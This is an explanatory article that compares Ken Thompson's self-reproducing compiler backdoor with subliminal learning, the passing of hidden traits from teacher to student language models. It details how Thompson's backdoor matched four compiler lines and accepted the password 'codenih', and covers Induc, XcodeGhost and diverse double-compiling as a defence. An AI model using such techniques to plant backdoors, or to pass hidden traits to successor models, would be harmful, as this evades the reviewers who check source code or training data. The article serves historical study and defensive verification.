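# Thompson's self-reproducing compiler backdoor and the passing of hidden traits from teacher to student models

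## What compilers and trained models inherit from their predecessors

In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that put a backdoor into a program it compiled and into every new copy of itself, even though the compiler's source code was clean. Programmers call this the trusting-trust attack. Four decades later, researchers found a seemingly related effect in language models, which they named subliminal learning. A model can pick up a trait from another model by training on data that has nothing to do with the trait. In both cases, a new system inherits something from an older one that people don't see when they inspect the inputs. How similar the two cases are depends on how programmers build programs and how developers train models.

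### Source code, binaries and the compiler before this one

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C or Rust. A compiler translates that text into a binary, a file of machine instructions, encoded as numbers, that a processor can run. Reviewers read the source because binaries are hard to read. One line of source may become a dozen instructions, and the names and comments that explained the line usually disappear. Anyone who trusts a program because its source looks fine is therefore also trusting the compiler.

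A compiler is itself a program, with its own source code and binary. Many compilers are self-hosting, which means they are written in the language they compile. The Go compiler is mostly written in Go, and the Rust compiler, rustc, is mostly written in Rust. Building a new version of rustc from source therefore requires an existing Rust compiler.

A compiler written in its own language can be built with an older binary of itself. The first Rust compiler was written in OCaml, but the project abandoned that version long ago. According to rustc-dev-guide's *What Bootstrapping does*, building a modern rustc now requires a slightly older rustc. The build script downloads a prebuilt binary of a recent beta release, called stage 0, which compiles the current source into stage 1. Stage 1 compiles the same source again to produce stage 2, the version that users install.

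Stage 1 follows the rules in the new source, but the old compiler chose its machine instructions. The second pass compiles the source again with stage 1, so the new rules also determine the instructions in stage 2. An optional stage 3 rebuilds the libraries with stage 2, and the result should match the earlier one unless something has broken.

Each Rust release is compiled with an earlier one, in a chain that goes back to the first Rust compiler, which was written in OCaml. If every compiler in the chain translates correctly, the old binary should produce a working successor and pass on nothing else. But the old binary produces the first new one, which produces the next, and someone who reviews only the current source examines neither.

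### Weights, base models and adapters

A language model has source code too, but reading it reveals little about how the model behaves. The code sets the shape of a network and the procedure for training it. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the learned numbers that set how strongly each node in the network acts on the next. Training adjusts these numbers whenever the model makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The weights are like a binary in that nobody writes them by hand and nobody can yet read them the way a programmer reads source code.

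In pre-training, developers run immense amounts of text through the network for weeks or months to produce a base model. Post-training then shapes that model for use. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and narrower set of examples. Experimenters tend to use "base model" more loosely, for whatever trained network they start from. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as its base, although the developer had already tuned that model to follow instructions. The looser sense is the useful one for questions of inheritance, because the answers depend on whether two models started from the same numbers.

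Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the existing weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, *B* with *d* rows and *r* columns and *A* with *r* rows and *k* columns, and the adapted model computes with *W* + *BA*. The number *r* is the rank. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 16 adjusts 128,000, or 0.8% as many.

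Vo and colleagues trained a chain of models, each a fresh copy of the same base model with a new rank-16 adapter, which takes little compute to train and can be removed. No trained weights passed from one model to the next, so anything a model inherited from its predecessor had to come through the training data.

### Two routes from an old model to a new one

Their design isolates one of two ways a new model can inherit traits from an old one. In the first, the developer copies the old model's weights and continues training. The new model starts with everything that was in the old one, and further training may or may not overwrite it. In the second, the new model trains on the old model's outputs. This doesn't require copying any weights, and the two models can have different architectures.

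Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Model Maps*, separate these routes in a list of 13 ways in which one dataset or model can influence another. Adapting a model's weights, generating data with a model, and distillation each have their own entry. The last two overlap. Synthetic data is any training data that a model has written. Distillation means training a student model to imitate a teacher model, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a special case of synthetic data, where the teacher is a stronger model whose abilities the developer wants to transfer. Hong and colleagues count something as distillation only where a developer uses the word, and they point out that developers train other models on plenty of teacher output without calling it distillation.

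A teacher model's output can reach a student as hard labels or soft labels, and the difference matters for anyone hoping to inspect that output. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. A student that trains on hard labels gets only the teacher's pick. If the pick is *v*, training lowers −log *p*(*v*), where *p*(*v*) is the probability the student gave that token. A student that trains on soft labels also gets the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the teacher gives 96% to Canberra and 3% to Sydney. The hard label is probably "Canberra", while the soft label also includes the 3% for Sydney and a tiny probability for every other token.

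A common way to train on soft labels is to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities,

Σ *p*(*v*) log [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)],

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, *p* is the student's distribution and *q* the teacher's. It reaches zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its model of that name, describes distillation of this kind over a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a thriftier version that uses only the teacher's probability for the one token that the student happened to pick. DeepSeek's engineers rejected that kind of shortcut because it makes the training signal noisy and often unstable.

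In both of these systems, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it, an arrangement called on-policy distillation. A reviewer could read all of the text without reading anything the teacher wrote, because the teacher provides only probabilities, about 128,000 per token in DeepSeek's case.

### How much training data now comes from other models

Xie and Hu (2026) note in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that developers turn to synthetic data partly because they are running short of human data. Synthetic data is also efficient. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model.

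Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) give the most detailed count in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*. They built an AI agent that traces a model's ancestry through papers, code and dataset descriptions, and ran it on four releases with unusually full documentation: OLMo 3 and DR Tulu from the Allen Institute for AI, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. The agent found 1,654 verified links. In 350 of them, something upstream, nearly always a model, had generated, filtered or otherwise processed training data. Only 28 involved one model reusing another's weights.

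That is about twelve to one in favour of the data route, but the ratio doesn't measure how much influence each route has. The 350 include models that only decided which documents to keep, which is a much weaker influence than writing them. Links also differ in how much they transfer, and a single copy of the weights transfers billions of numbers at once. The count also depends on what developers disclose, so Adhikesaven and colleagues call it a lower bound.

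A few models are used especially often. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, appears 70 times as a generator, filter, rewriter or judge, and DeepSeek-R1 appears 43 times. For each of the four releases, at least three quarters of the links lead to another organisation. Some links surprised the experts. DR Tulu's main paper names OpenAI models as the source of its training data, but the agent followed a reference in the appendix to another tool's code and found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 also contributed to it.

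None of those four releases comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, for which there is less evidence. Hong and colleagues mapped 15 model families by hand from published reports. Their map for OLMo 3 has 681 datasets, models and other components, while the one for Claude 4 has 56. They attribute such gaps to differences in disclosure, so a small map doesn't show that a model's ancestry is simple.

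The Allen Institute deliberately trained OLMo 3 on text from OLMo 2. Anthropic accidentally trained an early version of Claude 4 on Claude 3's outputs, which it had scraped from the web. The company worked this out after the new model repeated falsehoods that Claude 3 had made up. DeepSeek filters mass-produced, automatically generated text out of its web data to guard against model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that can occur when models are repeatedly trained on model output. Such a filter will presumably miss much of the text that models wrote one page at a time.

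The second route is routine among developers who document their training well, and they sometimes take it unintentionally. Outsiders can't put a percentage on its use at the largest closed developers.

### When teacher and student share a base model

In early experiments on subliminal learning, traits mostly passed from teacher to student only when the two had the same base model or closely matched ones. The effect's practical importance therefore depends partly on how often teachers and students are matched this way.

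In a post-training method that has spread quickly, the teachers and the student start from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights) by design. A developer trains several copies of the checkpoint into specialists, say one for mathematics and one for coding, then uses them to teach a single student. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as increasingly common at the frontier, and its examples include DeepSeek and NVIDIA. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) also studies this method.

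Other developers report similar mergers. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers, Motif 3's developers used seven, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports twelve. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives MiMo-V2-Flash, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as further examples.

In a test with six specialists, the student that Liang and colleagues trained recovered 97.0% of the specialists' average improvement over the shared checkpoint. Although the models had a common origin, before distillation the student and a specialist agreed on only 69% to 86% of their 32 most likely next tokens, depending on the subject. To narrow the gap, the researchers started the student from an average of the checkpoint's weights and those of all six specialists, so it inherited from the specialists through its starting weights as well as through distillation.

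Vo and colleagues mention two simpler cases, in which developers refine a model on its own outputs or fine-tune a base model on text from its instruction-tuned version. In both, teacher and student start from the same weights.

Outside such cases, a teacher and student are less likely to share a base than it might seem. Hong and colleagues found that teachers often come from the student's own organisation, but models from the same organisation need not share a base. According to *The Future of Facts* (2026), the smaller Qwen 3 models learned from larger ones. A model with 4 billion weights can't start as a plain copy of a much larger one, because their matrices have different sizes. Google has not disclosed which model was Gemma 3's teacher. When one company trains a model on text from another company's model, the two will usually have separate origins, unless the student is built on the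 same openly released weights.

A student model can also become a teacher. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a loop in which the newly trained model generates the data for the next round of training. Vo and colleagues call the resulting chain of models a lineage. It is machine learning's closest equivalent to a series of compilers that each build the next.

### Four conditions for a flaw that reproduces like Thompson's

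A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a system. It has a payload, which is what it does, and often a trigger, which sets it off. Most backdoors and most inherited defects are very different from Thompson's backdoor. Four conditions together distinguish his kind from the rest.

1. The flaw has a payload. It does something that an attacker could use or that would harm the people relying on the system. A compiler that puts two interchangeable instructions in an odd order has a quirk and no payload.

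2. It reproduces in each generation without further help from an attacker. The attacker acts once. After that every new version gets the flaw from the version before and can hand it on in turn. A flaw that reaches one successor and stops there fails this condition.

3. It is absent from what reviewers read. For a compiler that means the source code; for a model it means the training data and the training code. Absent is a stronger word than disguised. A clever bug that ten reviewers overlook is still in the source, and the eleventh may find it.

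4. It survives a rebuild from clean inputs. An intruder who tampers with a finished binary on a download server meets the third condition, since the source stays clean, but anyone who compiles that source again gets rid of the tampering. To meet the fourth, the flaw has to come back through the tool that does the rebuilding.

The tool in the fourth condition is the older binary for a compiler and the teacher for a student model. Rebuilding a student means training a fresh copy of a clean base model on teacher outputs that reviewers have checked. A developer who retrains without the flawed teacher has run a different test, like a programmer who compiles the source with somebody else's compiler.

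## Thompson's compiler: a backdoor that survives a rebuild from clean source

Thompson got the idea from a US Air Force report on Multics, a multi-user operating system for large computers. In *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis*, Karger and Schell (1974), two Air Force officers, looked for ways to break into Multics. They were particularly interested in trap doors, an older name for backdoors. A trap door patched straight into the binary would vanish as soon as somebody recompiled the system.

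Karger and Schell (2002) recall in their retrospective, *Thirty Years Later*, that the Pentagon's Multics contract required the manufacturer, Honeywell, to hand over the source code so that the Pentagon could recompile it.

The 1974 report described a way around this precaution. The most privileged part of Multics was mostly written in PL/1, as was the PL/1 compiler. An attacker could alter the compiler so that it added a trap door whenever it compiled one of the privileged modules, and left the addition out of the printed listing. Since the compiler also compiled itself, it could copy the alteration into every new version. Karger and Schell thought this would cost perhaps five times as much as their simpler attacks, which a foreign intelligence service could easily afford. They added in a footnote that an assembler, the simpler program that translates assembly language, would work equally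 well.

Karger and Schell planted an ordinary trap door in the Multics development system at MIT, though they didn't build the compiler version. Honeywell unknowingly shipped the trap door to the Pentagon. It was harmless as planted, but changing one instruction would have armed it. Their report hinted that it was there, but by their account no one noticed it until about a year after publication, when it produced an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

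### A program that prints itself

Thompson presented the attack in three stages in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He remembered reading about the idea in an Air Force document but couldn't say which one, so he asked his readers for the reference. Karger and Schell sent him a copy.

The first stage is a program whose output is its own source code, now usually called a quine. The obvious way of writing one fails. A program that prints a piece of text has to contain that text, and here the text would have to contain the whole program, including the text. Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, gives a one-line solution in Python:

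```python
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The first statement stores a string in `s`. The string is a template for the entire program, with the placeholder `%r` where the string itself belongs. The second statement replaces the placeholder with the string and prints the result. Python puts quotation marks around the string it inserts for `%r` and turns `%%` into a single percent sign. The output therefore starts with `s=`, continues with the quoted string and ends with `;print(s%s)`, which matches the program exactly.

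This works because the program uses one string twice, first as a template and then as the text inserted into it. The string needs only a placeholder where the copy will go, so it never has to contain itself.

Thompson needed two more properties for what came next. A self-reproducing program is easy for another program to write, and it can carry any amount of extra text along with it. Adding a comment in both places shows the second property:

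```python
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)#hi';print(s%s)#hi
```

This also prints itself, comment included. The extra text could just as well be working code.

### A number that only the binary contains

The second stage involves no attack at all. Programmers writing in C put `\n` inside a string when they want a new line. The machine needs a number there, which on most systems is 10, so the compiler has to turn those two characters into 10. In a C compiler written in C, the line responsible can look like this, slightly simplified:

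```c
if (c == 'n') return '\n';
```

This line defines backslash-n as backslash-n, which is circular. It works anyway because the binary that compiles it already contains the value 10.

To explain how the number gets into the binary, Thompson used the example of a programmer who wants to add `\v`, the code for a vertical tab. Writing `return '\v'` fails at first because the existing compiler doesn't recognize `\v`. The programmer looks up the number, writes `return 11`, compiles that and installs the result as the new compiler. The programmer can then change the line back to `return '\v'`, which the new compiler accepts. After one more compilation, the number 11 is nowhere in the source, but every compiler binary from then on supplies it to the next.

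Thompson called this as close to a "learning" program as he had seen. The vertical tab's character code meets three of the four conditions for a backdoor like his. It reproduces in each generation without help, it is absent from the source, and it comes back when somebody rebuilds the compiler. It doesn't meet the fourth, because it is harmless.

### Two Trojan horses in 99 lines

In the third stage, Thompson changed the compiler so that when it compiled `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords, it produced a version that accepted either the correct password or one he had chosen. Anyone who glanced at the compiler's source would have spotted this change, so he added a second one, which detected when the compiler was compiling itself and inserted both changes into the new copy. He called each change a Trojan horse.

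The second change has to be a self-reproducing program, because to insert both changes it must contain the text of both, including the code that does the inserting. Once Thompson had compiled the altered source and installed the binary, he could delete the changes from the source, and the binary would still add them each time it rebuilt the compiler.

The lecture only sketches this in a few lines. At a Linux conference in March 2023, Thompson said he had been waiting since the lecture for somebody to ask him for the code, and nobody had. Cox, a developer of the Go language, saw the video that September and asked for it. The program is 99 lines of C and a 20-line script, and the files date from June 1975. Cox thinks it can't be more than a year older, because the Unix version released in June 1974 would not have run the backdoor on the compiler's own source file, so the backdoor could not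 have copied itself.

The size surprised him. He had always imagined something that analysed the structure of a program deep inside the compiler. What Thompson wrote is closer to find-and-replace. He added a function call just after the point where the compiler reads a line of source, so that his code runs on each line before translation starts and can tack more text onto the end of it. It looks for four lines:

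- `namep = crypt(pwbuf);` is the line in `login` that encrypts what the user typed. The backdoor adds code that checks whether the user typed `codenih`. If so, the added code skips over both the encrypted password and the stored one, and the comparison that follows succeeds.
- `av[4] = "-P";` is a distinctive line in the compiler. The backdoor adds nothing here and only sets a counter to 1.
- `while(getline()) {` starts the loop in which the compiler reads its input. Other programs could easily contain the same line, so the backdoor acts on it only if the counter is at 1. It adds a call to itself and sets the counter to 2.
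- `fflush(obuf);` comes where the compiler finishes writing its output. If the counter is at 2, the backdoor adds a call to a function that writes out the backdoor's entire source text.

That last function is the quine. It stores the source text as a list of numbers, one for each character, with a percent sign marking where the list belongs. It writes the text before the mark, then the list, then the text after the mark, much as the Python program fills in `%r`. The short script produced the first list by converting the file into numbers. Thompson also made the backdoor switch off when a user had the compiler display the text it was about to translate, because the added lines would have been visible.

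Matching exact text keeps the code short but makes it fragile. If somebody had reworded the `av[4]` line, the next compiler would not have contained the backdoor. Rewording `fflush(obuf);` instead would have stopped the build with an error, because the backdoor would have added a call to a function without adding the function. Thompson's backdoor can work without further help from the attacker only while the maintainers leave a few particular lines unchanged. Karger and Schell had warned that this kind of trap door requires detailed knowledge of the compiler's design.

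### The rebuild, step by step

Cox ran the code on an emulated Unix system of the period, so the sizes at each step are known exactly.

1. He copied the clean compiler source, 12,902 bytes long, and added the two calls and the backdoor's text by hand. The altered source came to 20,501 bytes.
2. He compiled both versions with the clean compiler. The clean source gave a binary of 10,724 bytes and the altered source one of 12,918.
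3. He then gave the clean source to each of these two compilers. The clean one produced 10,724 bytes again. The backdoored one produced 12,918, from source with no backdoor in it.
4. He compared this new binary with the backdoored compiler that had made it. Six bytes differed, all in the name of the source file, which the compiler stores in its output. After another round the two files were identical.
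5. He installed the backdoored binary as the system's compiler and used it to rebuild the compiler and then `login`, both from clean source. The compiler was again 12,918 bytes long.
6. He logged in as root, the account with full control of the machine, with the password `codenih`.

In the fourth step, the backdoored compiler turns clean source into an exact copy of itself. A suspicious administrator who rebuilt the compiler and compared the result with the installed binary would have found them identical, and would probably have been falsely reassured.

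Unlike the vertical tab, this flaw has a payload, so it meets all four conditions. However, it adds 2,194 bytes to the binary, which anyone patient enough to read the machine code could find.

### The release inside Bell Labs

The backdoor was also installed on a machine other than Thompson's own, though the lecture does not make this clear. Dennis Ritchie (1982), who created C and worked closely with Thompson, wrote in *Joy of reproduction*, a message to an online discussion group, that "we actually installed this on one of the other systems at the Labs". The system belonged to the Programmer's Workbench group (PWB), which was adapting Unix for software developers elsewhere in Bell Labs. A catalogue entry, CNCF's *“Unix Support Group” event*, names a different group as the victim, but Cox went through many tellings of the story and concluded that it was PWB.

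In 2023, Thompson said he had arranged for somebody to steal the compiler from him, then watched to see whether they would find anything. In a discussion preserved in *Thompson trojan put into practice* (Linderman, 2021), his former colleague Doug McIlroy recalled that somebody at PWB noticed an experimental compiler on the research group's machine and grabbed it.

Taking a compiler that way was normal. John Mashey, who worked at PWB, explained why in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John Mashey* (2018). Ritchie kept adding features to C and then rewriting the compiler to use them, so PWB's old compiler usually couldn't compile his new source, and the group had to take the new binary too. This is the problem with `\v` on a larger scale, and it gave the people Thompson was testing a good reason to install a binary they hadn't built.

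A bug exposed the backdoor. In Linderman's thread, Thompson recalled that PWB recompiled the compiler twice and it grew by one byte each time. A mistake in his self-reproducing code added a zero byte to a string in every generation. (Cox points out that the file would actually have grown by two bytes every second time, because binaries on that version of Unix always had an even length.) Thompson didn't keep the faulty version, and the one that survives copies itself exactly.

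A second clue was in the list of function names that a Unix binary of that time included. One of the names in PWB's compiler appeared nowhere in the source. Mashey described this in a 1982 reply to Ritchie, which Plotnick later reposted in *Need trojan horse info* (1983). Mashey thought PWB would never have found the backdoor if Thompson hadn't been "lazy" and put the extra code in its own function. John Linderman, another Bell Labs veteran, believed that a colleague named Larry Wehr had listed the names, possibly because the file was growing.

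Thompson doubted that the PWB group ever worked out what was going on, but Mashey said that he logged in to Thompson's machine, where Thompson had left everything lying around, and found the code. Mashey is the better witness here, since he was in the group and told the story within a decade of the events, while Thompson was guessing at what other people knew.

The accounts also disagree about how the backdoor ended. Ritchie wrote that it lasted several months, until someone copied a binary from another system. In Thompson's version, PWB kept playing with the compiler until they broke the part that copied itself. According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of notes on the attack, they recompiled from assembly language and broke the chain by accident. We can't choose between these accounts with any confidence. Nobody in any of them got rid of the backdoor by reading the compiler's C source, which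 had been clean all along.

### The rumour that it escaped

According to a long-lived story, the backdoor got out of Bell Labs. The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, includes two reports that the doctored `login` reached BBN, a company that did much of the early work on the internet, and that somebody used it to log in there late one night under the name "kt".

Cox asked Thompson, who said the backdoor could not have reached BBN. The code doesn't match the story either, since it accepts `codenih` as a password for existing accounts and does not create a new account called "kt". Ritchie had promised in 1982 that no distributed version of Unix ever contained the backdoor, although he admitted to "considerable temptation" because the National Security Agency (NSA) was then acquiring the system. Mashey remembered overhearing Thompson and the cryptographer Robert Morris discuss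 whether they could slip it past the agency, and Morris saying that the NSA didn't really have a sense of humour.

The source code eventually became public in July 2023, when an archive of Unix history published a set of old tapes that Ritchie had donated. Thompson's file was on one of them, but nobody noticed it until Cox looked for it.

### Induc and XcodeGhost

Thompson chose a C compiler, but he pointed out that he could have used any program that handles other programs, even a processor's microcode. Attackers have since targeted programmers' tools, and people discussing his lecture often cite two cases.

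The first is Induc, a virus that security researchers identified in 2009. jpluimers (2016), in *Ken Thompson*, counts that year's attack on Delphi, a tool for writing Windows programs, as a real instance of what the lecture describes. When an infected program ran on a computer that had one of several older versions of Delphi, the virus added its own source code to the source of a standard library file, had Delphi compile the file, and left the compiled version where Delphi would use it. Every program the developer then built contained Induc, even if the developer's own source was clean. When another Delphi user ran one of those programs, the virus infected that user's copy of Delphi in the same way.

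Induc therefore reproduced through a compiler and, like Thompson's backdoor, had to carry its own source text. But it infected a library next to the Delphi compiler, not the compiler itself. Recompiling that library from its original source would have removed the virus, at least until somebody ran another infected program. The original version also had no payload beyond spreading. Induc comes closer to Thompson's attack than any other well-known case, but it fails the first condition and meets the fourth only for the programs that developers built, not for the library that infected them.

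XcodeGhost, a 2015 attack through Xcode, Apple's tool for building iPhone apps, did not reproduce itself. Downloads from Apple were slow in China, so some developers there got Xcode from file-sharing sites, where an attacker had posted altered versions. These versions linked extra code into every app they built, more than 4,000 in total, and that code sent details about the user's phone to the attacker's server.

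A developer could inspect every line of such an app's source code and find nothing wrong, and rebuilding the app with the same copy of Xcode would put the malicious code back. But an infected app could not infect another copy of Xcode, and no altered copy of Xcode produced another. Installing Apple's version and rebuilding the app therefore removed the malicious code. The same fix would not have helped PWB if the official compiler had contained the backdoor.

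XcodeGhost reached thousands of apps, including some very popular ones, without reproducing itself. This fits Cox's explanation for why Thompson's attack is so rare. People now run binaries for which they have no source, and when the source is available, almost nobody checks that the binary matches it. Programmers also routinely download and run strangers' code without reading it. An attacker with these options has little reason to write a quine. Cox, who found it easy to make a version of the backdoor for the modern Go compiler, doesn't think difficulty deters attackers.

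His argument is convincing about what most attackers will bother to do, but weaker as evidence that no such backdoor exists. PWB caught Thompson's only because of a stray byte and a function name, and a more careful programmer would have left neither. The only way to know whether a particular compiler has a backdoor is to test it, and the best-known test, diverse double-compiling, requires a second compiler that the attacker didn't touch.

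## Diverse double-compiling: checking one compiler with another

For two decades after Thompson's lecture, most people in computer security believed that nobody could detect a well-made backdoor of this kind. In *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2006) wrote that "everyone knows that there's no defense" and introduced a paper that offered a defense.

That defence grew out of a few sentences in *Re: LWN - The Trojan Horse* (Spencer, 1998), a message to a mailing list about open-source software. Henry Spencer pointed out that people can check most binaries by having several sites compile the same source and compare checksums. This helps less with a compiler, because every site may be using the same infected one. Switching to a different compiler doesn't settle the matter either, because two compilers rarely turn the same source into the same instructions. Spencer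 proposed compiling the compiler's source with both compilers, using each of the two resulting binaries to compile the source again, and comparing those outputs, which should be identical.

Spencer never pursued the idea and eventually forgot it, according to *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Wheeler, an American security researcher, named the method diverse double-compiling (DDC) and wrote the first detailed paper about it. Announcing the paper, Wheeler (2005) asked whether people should use computers at all if nobody could counter Thompson's attack. Wheeler (2009) recalled that some readers doubted DDC would work on compilers of realistic size. The paper also covered only compilers built from their own source. His doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), addresses both problems.

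### The procedure

The dissertation uses short names for the programs involved:

- `cA` is the suspect binary, and `sA` is the source code it supposedly came from.
- `cP` is its parent, the compiler that supposedly built it, and `sP` is the parent's source code. The parent is often just an earlier release.
- `cT` is a compiler of different origin that the tester trusts.

Write `compile(s, c)` for the binary that results when compiler `c` compiles source `s`. The tester makes two binaries in turn:

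```
stage1 = compile(sP, cT)
stage2 = compile(sA, stage1)
```

The tester then compares `stage2` with `cA` bit for bit. If `cG` is the compiler that built the parent, the suspect binary's supposed history looks much the same:

```
cP = compile(sP, cG)
cA = compile(sA, cP)
```

Both histories use the same source code in the same order and differ only in the compiler they start from. Neither the suspect binary nor its parent runs during the test, so a backdoor in either cannot interfere.

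Suppliers often compile a new compiler twice from the same source, as the Rust project does. `sP` and `sA` are then identical, and Spencer's message and the 2005 paper covered only this case.

Wheeler strongly recommends starting with a regeneration check, in which the tester repeats the steps that supposedly produced `cA` and sees whether they do produce it. A backdoored compiler can pass this check, as the surviving version of Thompson's does. But if the check fails, the tester learns that they have the wrong source, settings or libraries, and that DDC would fail too.

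### Why two different compilers must lead to the same file

DDC works even when the two compilers produce different code, though many people think otherwise and Wheeler has found the misunderstanding hard to correct. The binaries `stage1` and `cP` will almost certainly differ. In his dissertation, Wheeler explains why this doesn't matter, using the example of a C program that adds 2 and 2 and prints the result. Two compilers will turn it into different machine instructions, but both versions will print 4.

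Since `stage1` and `cP` are two translations of `sP`, they follow the same rules for turning source into instructions. The choice of `cT` may affect how fast `stage1` runs or how much memory it uses, but not what it produces. So when `stage1` and `cP` each compile `sA`, they should write the same file. Spencer compared them to machines that two manufacturers had built from the same blueprints and painted different colours. The trusted compiler can even generate code for another kind of processor, so that `stage1` runs on one type of machine and writes binaries for another.

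This works only if the programming language fully determines what `sP` does. Wheeler's second example is a program that reads a number, adds one and prints the result. If the input is 5, it prints 6 whichever correct C compiler built it, but if the input is 2,147,483,648, the results may differ because C guarantees only 16 bits for an ordinary integer. DDC requires the parent compiler to avoid such ambiguities only while it compiles `sA`, not on every possible input.

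Several earlier authors had suggested using a second compiler to remove a backdoor, but Wheeler found none who noticed that the result could match the original binary exactly. An exact match matters because one short command can check whether two files are identical, whereas no general procedure can determine whether two different programs behave the same way. If such a procedure existed, two programs could use it to compare themselves and then make its answer wrong, by behaving differently if the answer was "the same" and identically if it was "different".

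### DDC applied to Thompson's compiler

Suppose an administrator at Bell Labs had tried DDC on Thompson's backdoored compiler. The installed binary, `cA`, is 12,918 bytes in Cox's reconstruction, and the source code is clean. The compiler is built from its own source, so `sP` and `sA` are the same.

1. The administrator compiles the clean source with an unrelated C compiler. That compiler has no code that looks for Thompson's four lines, so it adds nothing. The size of the result, `stage1`, doesn't matter.
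2. The administrator uses `stage1` to compile the clean source again. Because `stage1` behaves as the clean source specifies, it writes the same file as Thompson's clean compiler did, which was 10,724 bytes long.
3. The administrator compares this file with the installed binary and finds that the installed one is 2,194 bytes longer.

The administrator doesn't have to know what the backdoor does or what triggers it. But the old compiler stored the name of the source file in its output, so the test would need to use the original file name, or even a clean compiler would fail it. The Programmer's Workbench group would also have had trouble finding a suitable `cT`, since even its own older compiler usually couldn't handle Ritchie's latest source.

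### What the proofs assume

The dissertation contains three formal proofs. A program called Prover9 found them, and a separate program, Ivy, checked every step. The main proof shows that if `stage2` and `cA` are identical, then `cA` does exactly what `sA` specifies:

1. Assume that `cT` translates `sP` accurately. Then `stage1` does what `sP` specifies.
2. Assume that `sP` specifies a compiler that translates `sA` accurately. Then `stage1` translates `sA` accurately.
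3. It follows that `stage2` does exactly what `sA` specifies.
4. If `cA` is identical to `stage2`, it does so too.

The proof doesn't depend on where `cA` came from or who built it. It requires trusting `cT` only to compile one program correctly. The trusted compiler can be slow, buggy or even malicious, as long as this doesn't affect the result of the test. In particular, it must not contain a trigger that responds to `sP` and adds a matching backdoor. The same conditions apply to the computer that runs the test and the program that compares the files.

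The main proof would be of little use if honest compilers failed the test. The second proof shows that they pass, given some further assumptions. The suspect binary and its parent must really have come from their published source code, and the parent must be deterministic, which means that it always produces the same output when it compiles `sA`. Some compilers use random numbers to choose between equally good instructions. Others sort items by their addresses in memory, which can change from one run to the next, or put the time of compilation in the output. Testers can often work around this, for instance by fixing the starting value of GCC's random number generator. Most compiler developers want deterministic output anyway, because it makes bugs easier to find. (Getting a neural network's training to produce identical weights twice is a much taller order.)

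The trusted compiler doesn't have to be deterministic. It could produce a different `stage1` every time, and each version would still generate the same `stage2`.

The third proof supports one of the assumptions in the second. If the compiler that built the parent translated `sP` accurately, then the parent does what its source specifies.

A failed test is harder to interpret than a successful one. It shows that at least one of the second proof's assumptions is false, but not which one. The cause could be a backdoor, a compiler bug, a timestamp or an unrecorded setting. A harmless binary could fail because its supplier built it with a different compiler from the one named.

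### Four demonstrations

Wheeler tested DDC on four compilers. The first was the Tiny C Compiler (tcc), in a test he had already described in 2005. He used GCC, a popular free compiler, as `cT`. The files didn't match, and it took him a lot of work to find the two causes.

One problem was a bug in how tcc converted numbers between types. The compiler that GCC built from tcc's source encoded certain instructions in three bytes, but because of the bug, the one that tcc built from the same source used six bytes for instructions with the same effect. The other problem involved the number 0.0, which tcc stored in 12 bytes although it needed only 10. Nothing in the source set the two spare bytes, so their contents varied. After Wheeler worked around both problems, the files were identical.

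This showed that DDC was practical, but it was weak evidence that tcc was clean. Wheeler had used the same version of GCC to build the first tcc in the chain and to check the last one, so a suitable backdoor in GCC could have affected both sides of the comparison.

Two of the other compilers were small Lisp compilers by the computer scientist Wolfgang Goerigk, one correct and one deliberately corrupted. The corrupted compiler contained a miniature version of Thompson's attack. When it compiled a mock login program that returned "this is the correct login", it changed "correct" to "incorrect". The two compilers produced identical code for a factorial program, and both could rebuild themselves from the correct source. The corrupted compiler would therefore have passed the self-rebuilding test that many compiler projects use to check for errors.

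With GNU Clisp as the trusted compiler, DDC produced a `stage2` that was identical to the correct compiler and different from the corrupted one. The corrupted binary had roughly 270 extra lines, including a check for the login program, which a correct compiler does not need. The extra lines also contained the compiler's own source text, with the number 2000 marking where to insert copies of that text, as `%r` does in the self-printing Python program. The code that inserted the copies calculated the marker as 1999 + 1 so that it would not replace its own search term.

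The fourth demonstration was on GCC. Wheeler's colleague Aaron Hatcher first tried to check the GCC binaries that came with Fedora, a version of Linux. He couldn't rebuild them, even with help from an engineer at Fedora's sponsor, Red Hat, because the project hadn't fully recorded how it built them. Wheeler therefore built his own copy of GCC 3.0.4 and used Intel's compiler, icc, to check it. This version was old, but icc had rejected several newer ones.

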